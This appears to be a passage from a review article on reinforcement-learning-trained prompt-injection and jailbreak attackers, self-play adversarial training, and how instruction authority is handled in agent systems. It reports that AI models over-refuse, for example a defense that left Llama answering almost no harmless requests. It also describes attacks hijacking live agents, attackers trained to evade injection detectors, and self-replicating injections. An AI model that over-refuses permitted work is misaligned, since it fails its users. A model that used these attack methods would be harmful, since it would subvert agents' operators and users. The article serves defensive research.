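The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of the pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best of six human-written templates. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%. But the templates were fixed, while AutoInject could adapt to each pair over many attempts, so a fairer comparison is with an evolutionary search given the same number of queries. On the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, AutoInject reached 36.6% and the search 13.9%. On two small open models, the two methods were about equal.

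RL-Hammer's best rates are much higher, but they come from InjecAgent, an easier benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Wen and colleagues gave the models the attacker's instruction as the user's own request, GPT-4o carried it out in only 63% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 40%, so these figures are a more realistic ceiling for the attack than 100%.

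They also tested four programs meant to detect injections. The strictest, a language model, flagged 85% of RL-Hammer's attacks. They then trained the attacker further with a reward for avoiding that detector. After that, none of the four flagged any attacks, and 97% of the attacks still worked.

### Transfer to models never attacked in training

An attack learned on one model is more dangerous if it also works on others, because an attacker can develop it on a private copy of an open model without a provider noticing. The next table gives RL-Hammer's success rates as percentages of 100 test cases. Each row is a separate attacker, and all the trained attackers also practiced on Llama 3.1 8B as the easy model.

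| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 1 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 63 | 72 | 18 | 6 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 92 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 0 | 8 | 83 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 77 |

Every attacker did best on a model it had trained against. Its success on other models depended heavily on which model it was trained against and which it was tested on. The attacker trained against GPT-5 succeeded on 63% of cases against GPT-4o, while the one trained against GPT-4o succeeded on 1% against GPT-5. Transfer was strongest between two sizes of Meta-SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. An attacker trained against the 8-billion-parameter version succeeded on 99% of cases against the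 70-billion-parameter one.

Nellessen and Kachman tested an attacker trained to send one message to their Qwen operator. They compared it with the same model before training, given either plain instructions to pursue the goal or advice on how to attack. The numbers are percentages of attempts that succeeded.

| Operator | Untrained, plain | Untrained, with advice | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (used in training) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 67.0 |
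| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1 | 9.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | 28.3 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4 | 3.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not given | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Only part of the 56.0% against Gemini reflects what the attacker learned, because Gemini already complied with 40.7% of the plain requests. Training made the attacker less effective against the last three models. GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku refused 99% of its attempts, far more than they refused when the untrained model attacked with advice. A style that gets past one model's safeguards can be one that another model has learned to reject.

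Nellessen and Kachman suggest that attacks transfer between models whose developers used similar safety data or methods. This may explain some of the results, but the attack worked much better on DeepSeek and Gemini than on the larger Qwen model, which is from the same family as the operator used in training.

Transfer also varies with the task. Chen and colleagues trained attacks on GPT-5-nano and tried them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time when they kept one injected goal and changed the user's task, and 55.8% of the time on a mixed set of eight pairs of user tasks and injected goals. In the mixed test, the agent finished the user's task only 6.7% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack. AutoInject beat RL-Hammer on most models in these tests, but with so few pairs, a few easily attacked tasks can dominate the average.

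### How much training adds

A capable model may be able to attack other models without being trained to do so. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested this with four reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems in writing before they answer. They gave each one written instructions to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations, with 70 harmful requests as goals.

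The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests led to a reply with the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. This rate doesn't measure how often a single conversation succeeds. The results for individual targets are more informative, though each still combines attempts by all four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a reply with the highest harm score on 90% of the requests, GPT-4o on 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%, or 2 of the 70.

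As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to give a response with the highest harm score on 90% of the requests, compared with 12.86% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

Reasoning ability seems to matter. When Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, only 4 of 900 replies reached the highest harm score. The average score was 0.885 out of 5, compared with 1.845 for DeepSeek-R1. Training a model to solve problems may therefore make it a better attacker as a side effect, although the comparison covers only one non-reasoning model and a small subset of requests.

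Training a model specifically to attack appears to help much more against well-defended models. DialTree's 8-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 71% of requests against Claude 4 Sonnet with one conversation per request, while four much larger reasoning models tested by Hagendorff and colleagues together succeeded on 2.86%. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Hagendorff and colleagues reserved the highest score for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, according to their 2025 preprint. But Guo and colleagues, who developed DialTree, also used their requests and judge to test several methods that prompt an untrained attacker, and the best of these reached only 26% on Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenAI likewise found that its trained attacker, GPT-Red, beat frontier models that were only prompted to attack.

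The benefit of training looks smaller when the untrained attacker gets many tries. In the banking tasks, Chen and colleagues let an untrained version of their attacker keep writing new attacks with the same feedback from GPT-4o mini. The untrained version succeeded on 88.3% of pairs against GPT-4.1-nano, and the trained version on 97.7%. Against the more resistant GPT-5-nano, the rates were 19.4% and 36.6%. Training therefore mostly saves attempts on an easy target, which matters if the provider limits queries or bans suspicious accounts, but on a harder target it also produces attacks that the untrained model misses.

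### Newer targets

Most of these results are for models that their developers have since replaced. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and the first GPT-5 models all date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers still use old targets because they are cheap and allow comparisons with earlier work. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), a defense paper, describes an RL-Hammer attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. The attack worked on the ordinary model after 20 passes of training but still failed on a version with the new defense. This single case doesn't establish how well the defense works in general.

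The clearest result on a 2026 model comes from Belaire and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4-mini, presumably in a later revision of their 2025 paper. Their attacker succeeded on 41% of requests within five turns when the model could see the whole conversation. The best of seven other methods reached 20%, and four of the seven never succeeded. GPT-5.4-mini was harder to attack than Llama 3.1 8B but still far from secure. Because it is a small model, the result may not apply to the strongest models. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models, which also suggests that newer models resist better.

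A model's age is only a rough guide to how well it resists attack, though. Slingshot failed in all 4,100 attempts against Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, but succeeded in more than half of its attempts against the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Newer agents may also behave in ways that older benchmarks can't score. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, but AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately. They suggest that training models to seek confirmation before sensitive actions could be an effective defense. Testing this would require a benchmark that simulates users' replies, including approvals from users who haven't read the request.

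## Training attackers and defenders together

Developers can use an attacker's successes for *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. But if the model stays frozen while the attacker learns, the collected attacks cover only that version's weak points, and mainly the one that earned the attacker the most reward.

Suppose one trick fools a model 90% of the time and another fools it 60% of the time. Because of mode collapse, the attacker uses almost only the first. The developer then trains the model on thousands of examples of the first trick, and that trick's success rate falls to 5%. The second still works 60% of the time because it hardly appeared in the training data. If the attacker were still learning, it would switch to the second trick, and the model could learn to resist that one too.

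In *self-play*, the attacker and the defender learn at the same time, each against the current version of the other. The term originally described programs that learned board games by playing against themselves, but AI researchers also use it when the two sides are separate models. Active Attacks uses a slower form of the same idea, repairing the target between rounds.

### One model in both roles

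Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present Self-RedTeam, which they first released in 2025. A single model plays both sides:

1. As the attacker, the model receives a request and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious.
2. As the defender, the same model answers the rewritten request. Each role reasons in private before it writes.
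3. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Training updates the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the rewards for the defender and the attacker are

$$R_D=h+f\qquad R_A=-h-f+v$$

The term $h$ is positive if the reply is harmless and negative if it is harmful. The term $f$ is positive if the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and negative if it does the opposite. The attacker also earns $v$ for keeping a harmful request harmful or a harmless one harmless, and loses the same amount for changing it. If each term is worth 1 point, the rewards before adding $v$ are:

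| Rewritten request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker does better when the defender refuses a harmless request than when it answers one, so the attacker learns to provoke needless refusals. The defender learns to avoid them. If half the requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that always makes the right choice averages 2. Without $f$, both would average 1, so refusing everything would not lower the defender's score.

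Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender would be safe against every prompt if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof uses a simplified game in which an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one, including a refusal, scores at least 0. If some prompt led to an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would always score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

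The proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge rates the reply as safe. Liu and colleagues extend the result to a game in which the defender must not refuse harmless requests. The defender can then no longer refuse everything, so the argument depends on its ability to reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is much of what the training is meant to produce.

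### What self-play changed

The next table gives results before and after training, in percent.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to disguised requests, WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 67.5 → 21.4 |
| Harmful replies to disguised requests, HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 94.8 → 96.0 | 95.6 → 96.3 | 92.4 → 94.9 |
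| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 → 97.9 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 98.4 → 93.6 |

The abstract reports that attack success fell by up to 95%. That matches Llama's results on undisguised harmful requests, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The models also improved considerably against disguised requests but were still far from secure.

To see how training against an opponent that is also learning affects the results, Liu and colleagues also trained each side alone. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, GPT-4o classified 86.3% of its attacks as using the same tactic. The attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns even when it started from unrelated requests. When both sides learned together through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

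When the 14B model trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of prompts, it soon gave almost no harmful replies during training. But on WildJailbreak it gave harmful replies to 50.5% of disguised requests, compared with 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared online, the two versions had similar rates of harmful replies (10.4% and 10.6%).

Self-play on its own also made the 14B model worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4o on a test of general instructions fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding training in which the model imitated its own earlier answers to harmless prompts, which raised the win rate to 38.1%. The added training made the model somewhat less safe, with WildJailbreak attacks succeeding more often than the 27.2% of the time they had without it.

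### Two models trained in turns

In June 2026, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft published AdvGRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. This version uses GRPO and keeps the attacker and the defender as separate models. It trains one model for ten steps while the other stays frozen, then switches.

GPT-4.1 gives the defender's reply a score $A$, from 0 to 1, for how fully it achieves a harmful goal. The attacker receives a reward of $A$ and the defender receives $1-A$. The attacker is also rewarded for writing a coherent prompt that stays on its goal. To discourage blanket refusals, the researchers mix in harmless requests from a dataset and reward the defender for helpful answers. Unlike Self-RedTeam's attacker, this one gets no reward for provoking a needless refusal.

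The attacker trains alone first. When both sides started without this step, the defender dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The table compares defenders that all started from Qwen2.5 7B. The first three columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last two give the percentage of harmless requests answered. AdvGame is an earlier method that also trains two separate models.

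| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest, harmless | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 95.6 | 99.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 82.8 | 98.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 81.2 | 94.4 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

The defender trained against the larger attacker was safer but refused more harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, it refused 11.2% of them, compared with 4.4% for the defender trained against the smaller attacker.

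The comparison with Self-RedTeam is uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues took Self-RedTeam's scores from the AdvGame paper, where it answered 82.8% of XSTest's harmless requests. Liu and colleagues report 96.0% for their own 7B model. The two figures may come from different versions of the model.

Self-play doesn't guarantee varied attacks. AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, even though the defender kept changing. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may explain the weaker results on DAN, whose prompts differ in style from the attacker's. They tried two methods that encourage more varied wording. One helped slightly, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

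### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied self-play on a much larger scale. It first used reinforcement learning to train the attacker that discovered the resignation-letter attack on ChatGPT Atlas's browser agent. That attacker could test a draft injection in a simulator, read the browser agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before submitting it. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI expected its attacker to have an advantage over them. By December 2025, the company had trained a new version of the browser agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

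GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on July 15, 2026, trains against a varied group of defender models that learn at the same time. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns reward for causing a valid failure, while the defenders earn it for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so the defenders can't succeed just by stopping work.

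The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on large amounts of text into a finished product. After training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including production models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had already helped train each production model since GPT-5.3.

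OpenAI's percentages count different things:

| Result | Model attacked | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| 84%, compared with 13% for human red-teamers | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios in which the attacker found a working indirect injection |
| From above 95% to below 10% | GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.6 Sol | The success rate of one class of direct injection, called Fake Chain-of-Thought |
| 0.05% | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct-injection attempts that succeeded, averaged over environments not used in its training |

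An indirect injection is attack text placed in outside material, while a direct injection usually means attack text sent straight to the model. The 84% and 0.05% figures involve different types of attack, different models and different units of counting, so they don't show a drop from one to the other.

The comparison with people used a copy of an existing red-teaming competition, whose scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made, so the gap may reflect the number of attempts as well as skill.

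An early version of GPT-Red discovered the Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks. Their name suggests text that imitates a model's own reasoning, and *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as planting a false note. The large drop in their success shows that training can mostly close a known weakness, but it is weaker evidence about weaknesses that GPT-Red hasn't found.

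A rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success, although the real successes may cluster in a few environments.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working AI-run vending machine in its office, made by the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practiced on a simulated copy, where it could see which software tools the machine's AI agent used. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order. The result shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent, but a test on one machine doesn't give a success rate.

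Another test measured what the training added by comparing GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5 prompted to act as an attacker. Each tried to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak sensitive data. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens. There were only ten scenarios, so each one accounts for ten percentage points of the success rate.

GPT-Red has kept finding new kinds of attack. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read one of these injections copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such attacks.

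### When more attacks give a weaker defense

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The underlying study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared agents trained on two collections. It did not find that adversarial training made agents worse than no training.

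The researchers collected attacks using RL-Hammer and PISmith, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Each attacked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The researchers saved every successful injection and trained new copies of the models on each collection, using either imitation or reinforcement learning. In imitation, the model learned to take the same steps with an injection present as it had taken without one. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward of 1 for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise.

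They then tested the trained agents on 40 new pairs with three attacks that had not appeared in training. One used prewritten injections, and the other two revised theirs over about 250 attempts. The last two rows of the table show how many of the 40 pairs the most successful of the three attacks worked on.

| | Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | Qwen3-4B, PISmith | Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith |
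|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs broken | 33.4% | 68.8% | 25.2% | 27.3% |
| Injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 1,671 | 1,783 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| Hijacked after imitation | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

PISmith collected more injections from both models, but training on its collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons. Only one gap is large, at 19 pairs against 11, and even that would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold if the two results were independent samples. According to Zorz, the researchers chose the 40 pairs because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Both trained versions of that model were therefore probably harder to hijack than the original.

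He and colleagues suspect that many of the injections were copies of a few strategies. For example, an attacker might learn to tell the agent that the user's task is already finished, then reuse that claim in thousands of wordings. To test this, they had a language model explain how each successful injection redirected the agent. Software reduced the explanations to a short list of strategies, and another language model rated how well the list explained attacks that neither attacker had written.

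If an attacker kept discovering new strategies, this rating should have risen as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's rating leveled off at about 0.20 out of 1 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's rating stopped improving or fell slightly after the early stages of training.

The researchers then trained an attacker of their own, with an additional reward for new strategies:

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-E)$$

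Success is 1 or 0, and $E$ measures how well the strategies already found explain the new attack. A successful attack with an $E$ of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.1, while one with an $E$ of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing. Rewording an attack doesn't raise its reward if the strategy stays the same.

This attacker's collection explained the unseen attacks much better, at about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. It also produced the best defense in all four comparisons. Agents trained with reinforcement learning were hijacked on 8 pairs for Qwen and 4 for Llama, and those trained with imitation were hijacked on 1 pair for Qwen and 2 for Llama. The new collection was larger than the other two, so having many attacks isn't harmful in itself.

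Duplication is a likely but unproven explanation. The collections differed in size and in how the attackers sampled, and nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgments. He and colleagues don't claim that missing strategies were the only cause.

Their attacker found varied strategies against a frozen model, while AdvGRPO's attacker repeated itself against a model that kept changing. Rewarding new strategies may therefore matter as much as training against a changing defender. Combining the two could also help, because some weaknesses appear only after a model has been repaired, and an attacker can't find those in a frozen model. OpenAI expects stronger defenders to push GPT-Red toward more diverse attacks, but its announcement doesn't include the number of strategies GPT-Red uses.

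### Robustness to other attackers

A low failure rate against the attacker that supplied the training data is weak evidence about attackers that work differently. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's injections, so its 0.05% failure rate partly measures how well it learned from GPT-Red. Testing in new environments shows that GPT-5.6 didn't just memorize particular cases, but the attacks still followed GPT-Red's usual patterns.

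Attacks not used in training provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam on single messages, then tested it with X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns. X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 88% to 80% against the 7B Qwen model and from 76% to 66% against the 14B one. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single prompt, fell by about half against the 14B model, from 21.8% to 10.8%.

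Attackers that adapt to a defense also give different results from fixed tests. On AgentDojo, prewritten injections succeeded 0.5% of the time against a Qwen model trained with a defense called SecOPD. An attacker that could keep revising its injections succeeded on 12 of 40 selected task pairs, or 30%. Those pairs may be harder to defend than the full set, which could explain some of the gap. The attacker hijacked the same model on 28 pairs before any defense and on 2 after training with PIPETTE. A small model wrote the injections, and He and colleagues note that more attempts or a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

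A developer could get a more informative failure rate by testing the defender against an attacker that had no part in the training, preferably one that another group built. If the defender rarely fails against the developer's own attacker but often fails against the other, it has mainly learned to resist the kinds of attack that its training attacker tends to use.

### The cost in refused requests and unfinished tasks

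A model that refuses everything is safe from jailbreaks but useless. LLM-LAT, one of the defenses that Liu and colleagues compared with Self-RedTeam, came close to producing such a model. It trains a model while disturbing its internal calculations. This stopped nearly all harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

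During a prompt injection attack, the agent should still finish the user's legitimate request while ignoring the instructions hidden in the material it reads, so refusing isn't the right response. The next table shows how many of 97 ordinary tasks the agents in He and colleagues' study completed without an attack.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 40.2% |
| Imitation, RL-Hammer's attacks | 49.5% | 15.5% |
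| Reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer's attacks | 54.6% | 29.9% |
| Full PIPETTE method | 64.9% | 41.2% |

After imitation training, Llama completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as before. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its reward didn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. An agent got 0 if the attacker hijacked it, and also if it ignored the injection but then gave up on the user's task.

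The full PIPETTE method teaches the agent to check for instructions in what it reads and to confirm that each planned action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on each token the agent writes. Training calculates how likely the token would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection, and how likely if it had been told to follow it:

$$r_{\text{token}}=\log\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{ignore})}{P(\text{token}\mid\text{follow})}$$

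If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the result is about 1.1, and training tends to make the token more likely. A negative result tends to make it less likely. The gains over the untrained agents are only three tasks for Qwen and one for Llama, so the safest reading is that the method avoided the usual loss.

OpenAI says it checked GPT-5.6 for needless refusals with tests it designed itself, and that normal capabilities were unaffected. It gives no refusal rates, so outsiders can't compare any increase in needless refusals with the gain in robustness.

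### Keeping the attacker internal

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only inside the company and keeps it separate from the models it releases. The released models can therefore learn from its attacks without users getting access to a model that specializes in writing them. Self-RedTeam doesn't offer this protection, because the attacker and defender share weights. Anyone who obtained the trained defender could give it the attacker's instructions, and it would probably attack better than an ordinary model.

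The case for keeping GPT-Red private is strong. It can break nearly all of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, and products built on older models may stay in use for years. Attacks also sometimes transfer to other companies' models. The vending machine's operator was still testing new safeguards when OpenAI published its results, and a public release would have given every other operator even less time.

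Keeping GPT-Red private also means that other companies can't use it to test their own agents, and outside researchers can't verify the 0.05% figure or find out whether most of GPT-Red's attacks rely on a few strategies. OpenAI could reduce these problems by giving independent evaluators supervised access, or by running GPT-Red on other developers' agents and reporting the weaknesses privately.

Keeping one attacker private also doesn't stop people from building others. The methods behind RL-Hammer, AutoInject and AdvGRPO are public. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker that jailbroke GPT-4.1 on about 90% of harmful goals within five turns. Models that had only lost their safety training succeeded on 11% to 55%. An attacker's skill comes mostly from training against a target, which anyone with access to a model and enough computing power can attempt. Withholding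 GPT-Red therefore protects mainly against people who couldn't afford to train something comparable.

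## Supervising instructions that pass between models

Adversarial training makes a model less likely to obey a malicious instruction, but even GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes fails against the attacker it trained against. A prompt-writing model rewarded for ordinary work can also produce an instruction nobody wanted. Developers therefore need ways to supervise instructions without relying on the receiving model's judgment.

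Suppose an online store uses an orchestrator. A customer wants to cancel an air purifier, and the orchestrator writes to a worker model, "Cancel the order and refund it to a gift card. The customer has approved this." The worker then uses the store's software to do both. The store can check several things along the way:

| Question | What the store can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
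| Who wrote the instruction? | Which model, in which version, produced the text | The model may have copied it from a customer's email |
| What authority does it have? | Where the software places the text in the worker's input | The worker may obey text that has no authority |
| What does it permit? | The tools, spending limit and deadline for this job | A permitted refund can still be a mistake |
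| What does the log contain? | The worker's input, its reply and every use of a tool | The worker's reasoning may be missing |
| Who can stop it? | Whether a stop order reaches the worker and its tools | Stopping doesn't reverse a refund |

With a reusable prompt, staff can check the wording once and then make sure nobody changes it. That isn't possible when a policy writes new text for every request. If the store's orchestrator sends 10,000 messages a day and each takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes 333 hours. A random sample of 100 takes a little over three hours, but if one message in 1,000 is harmful, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including one. A single large orchestrated job can create the same problem. Moonshot's K2.6 can coordinate up to 4,000 steps, according to figures Zhang collected, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 33 hours to review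 them all.

The store could improve its odds by having people read the messages that led to large refunds or other serious actions, and having software check the rest.

### Whose instructions count

OpenAI sets out how its models should treat instructions in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants them to behave. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, the company explains that every instruction has a level of authority, which settles conflicts. OpenAI (2025) listed these levels in the Spec's October 2025 version:

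| Level | Where the instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation |
| System | Other rules set by OpenAI, including its system messages |
| Developer | The company that built the application |
| User | Whoever is using the application |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override |
| No authority | Results from tools, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text |

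OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and calls the ranking itself "fundamentally unchanged".

A model can still use information from text that has no authority. It can repeat a shop's opening hours from a web page, but it should ignore a command on that page to forward the user's email, unless someone with authority has told it to follow the page's instructions. Prompt injection succeeds when the model obeys an unauthorized command, as ChatGPT Atlas did when it sent the resignation letter.

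An instruction's authority depends on the type of message that contains it, which the application chooses, not the model. For example, an optimizer added a line to one assistant's prompt telling it to log in with stored details whenever needed. This line outranks the customer in a developer message, has the same rank as the customer's own words in a user message, and has no authority in a tool result. The frozen model often can't tell that another model wrote the line, so a developer who puts a prompting policy's output in the developer message gives the policy a developer's authority.

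Putting the policy's advice in a tool result would be safer, but the frozen model might then disregard good advice too. A developer could give the advice limited authority, for example by telling the frozen model to use it to choose a method but never to change an amount, a recipient or a login. This would help only if the model respected the limit, so the developer would have to test whether it does.

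The placement of an instruction doesn't always settle whether the model should follow it, because users paste in text that other people wrote. In one of the Spec's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (US Social Security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. Nothing marks the article as a quotation, so the request appears to come from the user. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. In another example, a user tells the model to follow the instructions on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered to call for turning off two-factor authentication. The model should ask before doing so.

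The planted text in both examples is obviously suspicious. A planted instruction to use a slightly different supplier would be much harder for the model to notice.

### Anthropic's approach to other AI agents

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the document in training. It defines *principals* as those whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, operators (companies that build on Claude) and users. Another AI agent can be an operator or a user, because these terms refer to roles in the conversation. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else, including an agent that isn't a principal, as information. When Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user and treats their replies as information.

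In the store, both companies' rules would let the worker follow the orchestrator's message if it arrives in the user's slot, and would bar the orchestrator from obeying a command in the worker's reply. The main difference is that Askell and colleagues discuss AI principals directly, while OpenAI's October 2025 ranking bases an AI-written message's authority on the slot the application puts it in.

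Askell and colleagues also say that if an agent relays an approval it couldn't have given itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, which may need checking. The orchestrator's sentence "The customer has approved this" is such a report. The store could let the worker check it by recording the customer's approval in a database that the orchestrator can't edit.

Under the constitution, Claude should judge a message between agents by whether its human principals would approve of it if they fully understood it. This test is relevant to trained prompt writers, since a prompt that only hints at an exploit could look acceptable to a person who reads it quickly and still fail the test.

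Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A rule based on message slots is easier to test, because a developer can put the same command in each slot and count how often the model obeys. Judgment may work better in unforeseen cases, such as a plausible command in the right slot, but it is harder to measure. Both documents describe intended behavior, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

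### What an instruction permits

Authority determines whether the worker should follow an instruction, but the store also needs to limit what the worker can do. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec calls for an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which covers the goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must ask. In its example of booking a trip to London, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then waits for the user to agree.

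OpenAI suggested storing the scope as a record with separate fields for permitted tools, latest time, maximum cost and other limits, so that software can enforce it. If the model delegates part of the job, its subagents and any agents they create must work under the same scope.

Copying the record to each subagent isn't enough, though. If three subagents each receive a copy with a $4,000 budget, they can spend $12,000 between them while each stays within its limit. The software has to keep one running total for the whole job. A worker that only searches for hotels doesn't need permission to spend anything, so it should get a narrower scope than the orchestrator. In general, if $P$ is the set of actions that each participant may take, the software should ensure that

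$$P_{\text{worker}}\subseteq P_{\text{orchestrator}}\subseteq P_{\text{user}}$$

If software outside the model enforces the limits, no wording can get the worker to do something the user couldn't have authorized.

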